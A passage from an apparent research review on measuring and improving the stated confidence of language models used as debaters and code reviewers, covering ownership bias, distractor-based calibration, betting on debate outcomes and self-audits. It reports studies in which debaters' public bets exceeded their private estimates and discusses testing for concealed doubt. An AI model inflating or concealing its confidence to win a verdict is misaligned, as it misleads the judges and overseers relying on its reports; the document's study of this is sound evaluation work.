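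Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. The better-known tendency of models to agree with users would instead have raised confidence in the user's answer.

Presenting the answer as the user's clearly reduces overconfidence, but it is less clear whether it helps identify wrong answers, because the researchers did not report AUROC. The Brier scores provide partial evidence. Since one option in four is right, a model that reported 25% for every option would score 0.1875. With the answer presented as the user's, verbal categories scored 0.181, P(True) 0.208 and percentages 0.352, so only the categories did better than a constant 25%, and only slightly. The percentages may still have contained useful information, but they would have misled a judge who took them at face value.

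In a fresh conversation, the tester can use the prompt "Here is a question and a proposed answer. How likely is it that the answer is correct?" The tester should leave out any role given to the debater. Xu and colleagues found that models told to answer as an expert reported more confidence than models told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy was similar.

Ownership bias also complicates the test for concealed doubt. A debater that reports 95% confidence during the debate and 75% in a fresh conversation may not be hiding anything, because this bias alone produces a gap of about 20 points. To separate bias from concealment, the tester can add a third condition that presents the claim as the model's own earlier answer, with no debate to win. Only the difference between that condition and the debate is evidence of concealment.

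### With or without rival answers

Another weakness of asking about one claim alone is that a model with little knowledge of a topic may rate almost any specific claim about it as plausible. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that can't identify Kang Ji-hwan. The model might report 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990.

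The simplest remedy is to ask for the alternatives in the same prompt: "Give your three best answers and the probability that each is correct." But a model can make the three numbers add up to 100% by arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore ask about each answer separately. Their method, DINCo, has four steps.

1. The model answers the question, then generates several rival answers, known as distractors.
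2. The tester asks for the model's confidence in each answer independently.
3. The tester divides the confidence in the original answer by the total for all the answers.
4. The model answers the question several more times, and the tester averages the result of step 3 with the share of new answers that match the original.

Rival answers can overlap, so a small language model checks which ones repeat or contradict each other. If f(c) is the confidence in answer c and c₀ is the original answer, step 3 gives

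adjusted confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × d(c))

where the sum runs over the rivals. The weight u(c) is low when other rivals say the same thing, and d(c) is low when the rival doesn't contradict the original. The maximum prevents the adjustment from raising confidence when the total is below 100%.

Suppose the model gives 60% to 1980, 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1985. These add up to 150%, so scaling them to total 100% lowers confidence in 1980 to 40%. If only one of five new answers is 1980, the agreement score is 20%, and the final figure is the average of the two, 30%.

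The researchers tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and allowed ten model calls for each method that needs repeated calls.

| Method | GPT-4.1 ECE | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Several guesses in one prompt | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
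| Token probability of the answer | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| DINCo | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
| DINCo without token probabilities | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

DINCo is far better calibrated than the three early methods. Its advantage in discrimination is much smaller, and the model's probability of writing the answer discriminates slightly better than DINCo does. The version in the last row uses only stated numbers, so it matters most to anyone who can only read a debater's text. It separates right answers from wrong ones less well than repeating the question does. If the aim is to find false claims, a tester with ten calls and no token probabilities should probably use the calls to repeat the question.

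The method still gives testers an easy check for debates, where the opponent often supplies a rival answer. The tester can ask the same model about each answer in a separate, fresh conversation. If the model gives 85% to both and they can't both be right, the tester has little reason to trust either figure.

### With or without announced points

A prompt can also tell the model the penalty for a mistake. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a request for confidence, a set of announced points, and five short principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The points part might read, "A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and 'I don't know' earns 0.4 points." The points appear only in the prompt, and the model receives no training on them.

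A model that is right with probability p earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points by answering. This exceeds 0.4 when p is above 0.7, so the announcement amounts to asking the model to answer only when it is more than 70% sure. The announcement is useful because it gives the model a reason to admit doubt and a definite standard for doing so.

Zong and colleagues tested I-CALM on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess, which showed whether the withheld answer would have been right. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. Simply telling it to admit when it didn't know lowered the error rate further, to 22%, but it then answered only 29% of the questions.

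A stricter test compares I-CALM with a plain confidence threshold. The researchers ranked answers by stated confidence and kept as many as I-CALM had. This simpler method did better for GPT-5 mini, with 32% wrong. I-CALM did slightly better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (32% against 33%) and clearly better for Llama 3 8B (52% against 57%). The researchers also scored how well each method withheld wrong answers while keeping right ones, and reported that I-CALM improved on the threshold by 28.7% on average. Most of that average comes from Llama, the weakest model, which gained 78%, while Gemini gained 16% and GPT-5 mini lost 8%.

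Removing the confidence question from I-CALM cut the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 56% to 25%, and the model would have got many of the additional refused questions right. Asking for a number evidently affected whether the model answered, as well as recording its confidence.

Models don't seem to calculate expected points. When the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, GPT-5 mini's error rate stayed at about 42%, even though answering made sense only above 99.4% confidence. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, never answering would have maximised the score, but GPT-5 mini still gave two-thirds of the answers it had right. The announcement works more like a general encouragement to abstain than a threshold the tester can set precisely.

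The prompt also better suits debaters that choose their own claims, because they can decline to make doubtful ones. A debater with an assigned side can't abstain, and the prospect of winning the verdict may influence it more than imaginary points do. Training a model on such points is a separate technique.

For a claim a debater has already made, the evidence favours using the fresh-conversation prompt given earlier with a scale from 0 (no chance) to 20 (certain). The prompt and the scale come from separate experiments.

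### Why stated confidence runs high

Much of the overconfidence appears during post-training. A base model has learned only to continue text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and produce answers that people like. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of their six models on MMLU, using the token probabilities of the answers. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points. One explanation they cite is that the reward models used in post-training, which score answers in place of human raters, tend to favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

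*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for the parts of a model that produce inflated confidence ratings. The researchers studied two three-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer in the transcript with the correct one and asked for the rating again. They focused on cases where this sharply lowered the rating, meaning the model had given its own wrong answer a much higher rating than the correct one.

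They compared the model's internal activity in the two versions and traced the difference to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. For Qwen, eight of the ten most important components on one dataset were also in the top ten on the other two, so the inflation doesn't seem to depend much on the topic. They found a similar pattern in a model with seven billion parameters.

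Adjusting ten components while the model stated its confidence reduced Qwen's ECE on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11. Llama's ECE fell from 0.57 to 0.02 in the best case. Part of this improvement is probably a uniform shift in stated confidence. A weaker adjustment gave Llama a higher ECE (0.06) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), which suggests that the setting with the lowest ECE made stated confidence somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and much larger models may not work the same way.

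### Doubt that affects behaviour

A model that reports inflated confidence may still have a usable sense of doubt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. They used the token probabilities from the first round to predict whether a model would abstain in the second. For GPT-4o, this internal confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. The model was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%.

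To test whether confidence caused the choice, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added the difference, or its opposite, to the activity while the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

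Stated confidence, given in ten verbal categories, also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. So the reports reflect something that affects behaviour, but they were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemma's internal activity also predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.59. A model can therefore act consistently on its doubts even when they are misplaced.

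These findings fit with the overconfidence research if the model has an internal sense of doubt that its stated confidence conveys badly. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 reports. In about a quarter of those cases, the same model chose to pass when a wrong answer would lose it two points, although answering was worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. A choice with consequences may therefore reveal doubt that the stated confidence does not. But the choices and the stated confidence were almost unrelated in these models, so neither can replace the other.

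### Answers bunched near the top

The clearest warning sign is a debater that reports confidence between 80% and 100% however hard the question is. Xu and colleagues describe this range as typical of the usual confidence prompt. In their results, when GPT-4o answered and then rated itself, its ECE was 0.03 on high-school biology, where it was right 95% of the time, and 0.49 on expert chemistry. The model looked well calibrated on the easy questions because its usual confidence happened to be close to its accuracy on them.

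A tester can check for bunching first, by plotting the confidence reports for a set of easy claims and a set of hard ones. If accuracy falls from 95% on the easy claims to 35% on the hard ones and the reports barely change, a judge should ignore them. Bunched reports can still be useful, though. In Dai and Wang's tests, 85% of GPT-5.2's reports were one of three values, yet it had the highest AUROC of their six main models. When reports are that close together, a judge who rounds to the nearest ten or treats everything above 80% as "confident" will lose most of the information.

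## Asking debaters for their chance of winning

In a competitive debate, a tester can also ask how likely the debater is to win, which is a different question from how likely its claim is to be true. Suppose the judge picks the true side with probability j, and the debater thinks its own claim is true with probability t. Its chance of winning should then be

P(win) = t × j + (1 − t) × (1 − j)

The model judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were right 76% of the time. With a judge that accurate, a debater that knows its claim is false should still report a 24% chance of winning, and one that is 90% sure of its claim should report 71%. If the judge is right only half the time, every debater should report 50%, and the reports don't indicate who is right.

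Asking both debaters for their chance of winning is still useful because it lets a tester find overconfidence without an answer key. A debate has exactly one winner, so if the two chances add up to more than 100%, at least one debater is overconfident.

### Ten models, six motions and a private bet

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships. The models dated from early 2025 or before and included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The motions had no answer key, but each specified what either side had to prove.

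Each debate had three rounds. Both models wrote their opening speeches at the same time, without seeing each other's. In the rebuttal, each had to quote its opponent's exact words before answering them, and in the final speech it had to weigh the main points of disagreement. After every speech, the debater bet from 0 to 100 on its victory and explained the bet privately in writing. The prompt encouraged it to think of the bet as dollars.

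The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In the first, different models faced each other. In the second, each model debated a copy of itself and knew that its opponent was equally capable. The third was the same, except that the prompt also gave the chance of winning as exactly 50%. In the fourth, copies debated each other and could see each other's bets.

### A check that needs no judge

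If two well-calibrated debaters have the same information, their estimates of their own chances of winning must add up to 100%. In this experiment, their information differed slightly because each debater placed its bet before reading its opponent's speech from the current round. Both could reasonably think they had just made the better speech, so two bets of 60% in a single debate don't prove that either debater was poorly calibrated.

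The check does hold on average. A calibrated debater's average bet equals the share of debates it wins, and the two sides' shares add up to one:

average bet of side A + average bet of side B = P(A wins) + P(B wins) = 1

The average bet across both sides must therefore be 50% after every round. One debater may have good reason to raise its bet after reading a weak rebuttal, but the debater that wrote the rebuttal should then, on average, lower its own.

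Even when debaters have different information, calibration limits how often both sides can be very confident. Suppose calibrated debaters on one side bet above 75% in a share a of the debates, and those on the other side do so in a share b. Each side must win more than three-quarters of the debates in which it bets this high. Each debate has only one winner, so 0.75a + 0.75b is less than 1, and a + b is less than 4/3. The two sides' losses on these bets therefore number less than (a + b)/4 of all debates, which is below one-third. One side loses whenever both bet above 75%, so this must happen in less than one-third of debates. Prasad and Nguyen call it mathematically impossible for both sides to be this confident. That is too strong for a single debate, but calibrated debaters cannot both be this confident in a third or more of their debates.

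The judging was unreliable, but neither argument depends on who judges the debate. A panel of six AI judges decided the debates between different models. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of them, and only 38.3% of the verdicts were unanimous. If a debater bet 80% and lost, it may have misjudged its own performance, been assigned the harder side, or faced a panel that could have decided either way. Scoring individual bets against these verdicts would not distinguish between these causes.

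An advantage for one side doesn't change the average bet of calibrated debaters. If the Opposition wins 70% of the time, Opposition debaters will bet 70% on average and Proposition debaters 30%, which averages 50%. Disagreement among judges makes the winner harder to predict, which should move bets closer to even, but it can't give both sides a better than even chance.

### Both sides expected to win

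| Condition | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Debates with both closing bets above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copy, told the odds were 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copy, bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Debaters facing a different model ended with an average bet of 83.3%, so the two sides' chances added up to about 167% instead of 100%. Both sides bet above 75% in nearly twice as many debates as would be possible if they were well calibrated. When debaters faced copies of themselves, the share of such debates was only about the maximum possible with good calibration, so the average bets are better evidence of overconfidence there.

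The debaters' average confidence rose from one bet to the next in every condition, even though they had read more of their opponent's case each time.

Debates against copies are the best way to judge individual models, because a model that bets 79% against assorted opponents might be stronger than they are, but no model can beat a copy of itself more than half the time. Opening bets against a copy averaged 77% for a small reasoning model from DeepSeek and 71% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 43%, though its twelve bets varied so much that this is compatible with 50%. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that larger models, reasoning models or models with better benchmark scores were less overconfident.

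Debaters told in the prompt that their chance of winning was 50% gave opening estimates that averaged 50.0%. This is not clear evidence of good calibration, because some of them were only repeating the number in the prompt (o3-mini answered 50% all twelve times). The average still rose by almost 6 points after the rebuttal. It rose again in the final round, but by an amount small enough to be chance.

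Telling debaters their odds is also a poor remedy outside this set-up. It works here because the odds between copies of a model are known in advance, at least once each copy has argued both sides equally often. In a debate over a factual question, the debater with the false answer should usually expect to lose, and a prompt that puts its chance at 50% would hide what the judge wants to know.

### Public bets and private reasoning

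The experiment shows either no effect from making bets public or a large one, depending on what the prompt said. According to the study's tables, the prompt for public bets only implied even odds. If so, making the bets public seems to have changed nothing. The opening average was 63.5%, against 64.1% when copies bet in private without being told the odds, a difference well within chance. But the prompt printed in the appendix gives the chance of winning as exactly 50%. If the appendix is right, the proper comparison is with the debaters who knew the odds and bet in private. They opened at 50.0% and closed at 57.1%, so making the bets public would have added 13.5 points at the start and 17 by the end.

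The private explanations can also be checked for bluffing. Between 40% and 50% of them contained a numerical estimate of the debater's chances, which Prasad and Nguyen compared with the bet. The estimate and the bet did not match in 9.4% of these cases in debates between different models, 17.6% between copies betting in private and 20.4% between copies betting in public. In both conditions with copies, the bet was higher than the private estimate in about 15% of cases.

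The researchers take these gaps as a reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. But the bets matched the estimates in about 80% to 91% of the cases that could be compared, depending on the condition, so bluffing explains little of the overconfidence. Most debaters seem to have overrated their chances in their private reasoning too. The comparison leaves out explanations that gave no number, and a model that wanted to bluff could have done so in both its bet and its private reasoning.

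Some of the gaps may come from the betting format. The study describes the bet as an even-money stake, meaning that a debater who bets b dollars gains b if it wins and loses b if it doesn't. With a probability p of winning, its expected gain is

p × b − (1 − p) × b = (2p − 1) × b

For any p above one-half, this is largest when b is as large as possible. A debater that thinks it has a 60% chance of winning should bet 100, and one that thinks it has a 40% chance should bet nothing. In one of the study's examples, a model bet the maximum for strategic reasons. The averages show that most did not, but a debater that partly follows this reasoning will still bet more than its actual estimate of its chance of winning.

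A quadratic payment removes the incentive. Let y be 1 if the debater wins and 0 if it loses, and let the payment be

1 − (y − b/100)²

A debater with a 60% chance of winning now expects a score of 0.76 if it bets 60, which is its best bet, and 0.60 if it bets 100. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) used a similar rule that gave human debaters lottery tickets for accurate predictions.

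It is unclear whether a better payment rule would affect a language model's answers, since the model never receives the money. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), models gave their confidence in statements about the future and then bet on them at market odds. Their bets were often irrational given the confidence they had just stated. A tester who wants a probability should probably ask for one without mentioning money.

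### Prompts that might restrain the bets

Prasad and Nguyen tried three further prompts, all in debates between copies of the same model. The most successful asked debaters to consider why their opponent could win. With this prompt, the debaters' average bet rose by about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 11 points without it.

The smaller rise overstates the prompt's effect, because debaters who received the prompt opened 3 points higher than those who did not (67.0% against 64.1%) and so had less room to rise. The closing bets are a fairer comparison, and the prompt lowered their average by 5 points, from 75.2% to 70.1%. A calibrated average would have been 50%, so four-fifths of the overconfidence remained.

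The other two prompts did less to slow the rise. One put the question in the third person, and the other falsely described the opponent as stronger than the debater. Closing bets averaged 76.7% with one of them, slightly higher than with no remedy, and 70.6% with the other. Either figure would be too high for debaters who believed their opponent was stronger, since they should have bet less than 50%. Deceiving a debater about its opponent is also a bad way to get an honest estimate, because a debater that believes the false description will estimate its chances against an opponent it isn't facing.

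Research on people suggests why thinking about the opponent might help. Rose (2007) describes students who expected to compete one-on-one in a trivia contest. When the category was easy, they were far too optimistic, because they thought about how well they would do and hardly considered their rival. With hard categories, the same habit can make people too pessimistic. A model that has just written a fluent speech may be like a student facing an easy category. If so, debaters should become less confident when their side of a motion is very hard to argue, even if the other side is just as hard. The debate experiment did not vary difficulty, so it did not test this prediction.

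A tester could use a prompt such as: "Exactly one side will win this debate. First give the best reason a judge could have for choosing your opponent. Then give the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the judge will choose you." Unlike a self-audit, this prompt allows for reasons other than a fault in the debater's claim, such as the opponent having better evidence or the judge missing something.

### Lower bets and better bets

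The opponent question may have lowered the bets of eventual winners and losers by the same amount, or it may have lowered the losers' bets more. None of this shows which happened, so we can't tell whether the question helped debaters recognise when they were losing.

A lower average confidence could reflect only a more modest way of talking. The data can't rule this out, because the researchers tested the remedies only on debates between copies of the same model and collected verdicts only for debates between different models. The evidence for the opponent question therefore has the same gap as the evidence for prompts that tell coding agents to look for bugs.

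Anyone who has both debaters' bets can correct the average without a prompt by dividing each bet by the sum of the two, much as DINCo does with rival answers. Bets of 85% and 75% become 53% and 47%. The average is then always 50%, and none of the prompts came close to that. A prompt is therefore worth adding only if it makes the relative size of the bets better at predicting the winner.

Testing whether bets predict wins requires verdicts the tester can trust. With 60 debates and evenly matched sides, the debater with the higher bet would win between about 37% and 63% of the time by chance, so the test would miss a modest amount of information in the bets. Bets should also be compared with simpler predictors. On Prasad and Nguyen's motions, always predicting an Opposition win would have matched the panel's verdict 71.7% of the time. A better test would use factual questions with an answer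 key, give each debater both sides of every question, and ask separately for the chance of winning and the chance that the claim is true.

### Human debaters

People who debate competitively are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen compare their models with American college debaters, who put their own chances of winning at 65% on average. The models' opening average was higher against other models, at 72.9%, but about the same as the debaters' against copies of themselves. The forecasts differed more in their spread, with a standard deviation of 35 points for the debaters and only 8 for the models. The debaters sometimes gave themselves little chance of winning, while the models nearly always put theirs above 50%.

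A wide spread of forecasts is useful only if debaters tend to lose after giving low ones. Meer and Van Wesep's *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, the original study of the college debaters, compared predictions with results and found that experience did not eliminate overconfidence but did make predictions more accurate. Forecasts can therefore become more accurate while their average stays too high. Nobody has shown this for model debaters, and the narrow range of their forecasts leaves less room for it.

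The college debaters' forecasts could reflect two errors, because debaters can overrate their own skill or the side they have to argue. Schwardmann and colleagues isolated the second error at four international competitions, where 473 debaters were randomly assigned a side and had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, each debater estimated the probability that the proposing side would win most of the other debates on the same motion. Those defending the motion gave estimates about 6 percentage points higher than those attacking it.

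After an hour of debate, the two sides were still about 8 points apart, although debaters counted more arguments for the other side than they had before. Raising the prize for accurate predictions from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on the gap. The researchers traced part of it to preparation, because debaters work mainly on arguments for their own side and then don't correct for that imbalance.

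A gap of 6 points means that each side was only about 3 points more favourable to its own case than the midpoint between them. If the college debaters were similar, most of their 15 points of excess confidence probably came from overrating their own skill. A tester could ask a model debater the same question, namely how often its side would win if other models argued it. An inflated answer would suggest that arguing for a position had changed the model's view of it, while a realistic answer would suggest that the model overrates its own speeches.

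### Newer models

All ten models in the experiment now have successors, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them. The closest test is *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), which tracked the confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as they built on their own earlier answers over several turns, with no opponent and nothing to win. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly less confident, while the debaters had become more confident. The drift was largest on open-ended questions and close to zero on factual ones. The debates were about policy motions, which are open-ended, so the rise in confidence that Prasad and Nguyen measured may be smaller when debaters argue about facts.

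Two other experiments suggest that overconfidence persisted in models after those of early 2025, though neither measures a debater's chance of winning a verdict. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect until they agreed, and those that defended an answer against criticism did not become less sure of it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) had models choose between their own answers and other models' on questions with known solutions. One of the stronger models chose its own answers 73% of the time, but its true win rate was 66%. Weaker models underrated themselves. This suggests that overconfidence may grow with ability, whereas Prasad and Nguyen found no relation between the two.

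The experiment cost $13 in model fees. Anyone planning to rely on a current model's estimate of its chances of winning could cheaply run the model against a copy of itself, which would be more informative than extrapolating from the old results.

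## Asking a debater to name a fault in its own claim

A self-audit concerns only the claim, regardless of how likely the debater is to win. Most of the evidence on how to run one comes from studies of coding agents and question answering. Only one experiment in this section involved a debate, which was cooperative.

### The four steps

A full self-audit has four steps.

1. The debater states its claim, including the conditions under which it should hold: "This function returns the average of any list of numbers."
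2. It searches for one specific case in which the claim is false, and may answer that it found none.
3. It says what someone would observe if the fault were real: "Calling the function on an empty list causes a division-by-zero error."
4. It gives the probability that the claim, as stated in step 1, is true.

The first step fixes the claim's wording so that the debater can't narrow the claim to avoid a fault. Otherwise, a debater that thinks of the empty list as a counterexample can decide that it meant only non-empty lists, and report no fault.

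The third step gives the judge something to check. It also exposes answers that are too vague to check, such as "The function may have trouble with unusual input."

The debater gives its confidence last so that the search for a fault can affect it. Reasoning before giving a confidence does not always make it more accurate, however. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested a version of GPT-3 on question answering and found that several prompts that made it reason first also made it more overconfident. When the model expressed concerns in its answers, such as a lack of evidence, its confidence was about 13% lower.

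One prompt can cover all four steps: "State your claim exactly. Then look for the most serious specific case in which it is false. If you find one, describe it and say what someone would observe if you are right. If you find none, say so. Finally, give the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the claim as stated is true." None of the experiments below tested this whole sequence, but they are relevant to the choices within it.

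### Checking a claim or looking for what is wrong with it

A prompt can ask a model to verify a claim or to find what is wrong with it. Kaddour and colleagues' study of coding agents is the closest controlled comparison of the two. They drew 100 programming tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks require changing 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which all now have successors, attempted the tasks. Their finished code changes, or patches, passed the tests on 35%, 22% and 27% of the tasks, respectively.

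Fresh copies of the same model then estimated the chance of success. They could search and read the code but not change it or see the test results. Some gave an estimate before the work began, from the task description and the existing code alone. Others followed the work in progress, and others reviewed the finished patch. The ordinary reviewers estimated whether the patch was correct. The researchers told the bug-hunting reviewers to find and report problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving an estimate.

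| Model | Estimate | Points above actual success rate | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before the work | 35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | Ordinary review | 39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | Bug-hunting review | 26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before the work | 77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | Ordinary review | 55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | Bug-hunting review | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
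| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before the work | 37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | Ordinary review | 34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | Bug-hunting review | 20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Bug hunting gave the best calibration for all three models. It also reduced the share of failed patches that reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of success, from 72% with ordinary reviewers to 45% with bug-hunting reviewers. But a prompt that merely lowered every estimate would have improved both results too.

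This is roughly what happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates shifted by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones. Recalibration did better, but this was easy to achieve because the estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. A curve that moved nearly all of them close to 35% was enough to make them well calibrated.

The other two models lowered their estimates more on failed patches than on successful ones. Claude's fell by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Their AUROC also rose. With so few successes in the sample, neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini). Bug hunting may therefore have added information for two of the three models, but confirming this would take a much larger test.

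Even the improved estimates were poor if taken at face value. The bug-hunting reviewers had Brier scores of 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Someone who ignored the reviewers and gave every patch its model's overall success rate would have had better scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

When the bug-hunting prompt works, it can expose a fault that an ordinary review misses. One task was to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, return an extra identifier in its search results. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches. The ordinary reviewer noted that this matched how the code handled similar identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of passing. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that the function building the response would leave out the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. The bug-hunting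 reviewer had in effect carried out the third step of the self-audit, since anyone could confirm the fault by running a search and looking for the missing field.

Bug hunting also reduced false agreement between the models. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With bug hunting, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those predictions were right. The number of tasks on which all three were wrong fell from about 76 to about 27. Some of that change may come from seeing a patch, because the reviewers who predicted before the work began had none to look at.

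A bug-hunting review cost $0.52 and an ordinary one $0.23. The extra 29 cents is trivial for a single important claim, but nobody knows how ordinary reviewers would have done with the same budget, for example by reviewing each patch twice and averaging the estimates.

This study did not involve a debate, so the reviewers had no side to defend, no judge to persuade, and no reason to hide a fault. The results are therefore evidence only about faults that a model overlooks, not those it conceals. A debater trying to win may also search less hard for faults than these reviewers did.

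### Doubts before and during the work

For all three models, reviewers that had not yet seen a patch separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviewers that had. The differences were small enough that they could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that a tidy-looking patch makes the reviewer more confident. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, the model's estimate before the work was a 45% chance of success, with a warning that the solution depended on knowing the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software underneath. The resulting patch looked sensible but failed, and the reviewer that saw it had estimated an 82% chance of success.

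Before the debater has an answer to defend, a tester can ask it, "What is an answer to this question most likely to get wrong?" In the later self-audit, the tester can ask whether the debater's claim avoids that mistake. This also works when the tester assigns the claim, provided the first question comes before the assignment.

Doubt that grew during the work was much less useful. The researchers asked the agent for estimates after it had taken 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. GPT's average estimate fell from 67% to 47%, and its ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both the 25% and 75% checks. Claude's average fell from 58% to 17%, and its estimates dropped slightly more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). Only Gemini's estimates became more informative, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

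If debaters behave the same way, a judge should give little weight to a debater sounding less sure as the debate goes on. The agents may have become more aware of how much work was left, which happens in both good and bad attempts.

### One fault or a list

A self-audit can ask for the most serious fault or for every fault the debater can find. A list is more likely to include the fault that matters, but it also gives the judge more chances to confirm something that isn't really wrong. If the judge wrongly confirms a fault in a true claim with probability f, and the debater lists n faults that the judge checks independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

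1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In the earlier example of checked faults, f was 10%, checking a single fault exposed 60% of the false claims, and a confirmed fault raised the chance that a claim was false from 30% to 72%. With a list of five faults, the false-alarm rate rises to 41%. Even if the list always contained the real fault and the judge always recognised it, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 2.4 (1 / 0.41), and a confirmed fault would raise the chance that the claim is false to only 51%.

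When the check is more reliable, asking for a list of faults becomes better than asking for one. Suppose the judge can run the code and wrongly confirms only 1% of faults. Asking for five faults then produces a false alarm in 5% of true claims, and a confirmed fault still means a 90% chance that the claim is false. Asking for a single fault would raise that chance to 96% but miss 40% of the false claims. A list is therefore better when checking is easy and accurate, as with code, while a single fault is better when the judge has to assess each one by reading an argument. Experiments have not yet compared the two directly.

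Asking for the "most serious" fault doesn't stop a debater from choosing a harmless one, but it makes the choice easier to criticise. If an opponent finds a worse fault, the judge can infer that the debater either missed it or left it out.

### The same conversation or a fresh copy

The tester can run the self-audit in the conversation where the debater made its claim, or give the claim to a fresh copy of the model. Ownership bias raises a model's confidence in its own earlier answers and can make it worse at recognising its failures.

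In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for an earlier set of programming tasks and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. Ratings rose most for failing patches, which a self-audit should rate low.

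The fall in AUROC is more likely to carry over to other settings than its level, since Kaddour and colleagues also used fresh copies and their ordinary reviewers did little better than chance. When Khullar and colleagues pasted another model's patches into the conversation as if the rating model had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A self-audit test that used another model's claims would therefore have missed the problem, so the debater should write the claims it audits.

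In the same study, telling a model outright who had written a patch made little difference, while the patch's position in the conversation mattered much more. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that all ten of its model judges gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another's. Most raised the scores of their "own" text and lowered the scores of the other text, and the rest did only one or the other. The simplest precaution is to present the claim to the fresh copy without naming an author.

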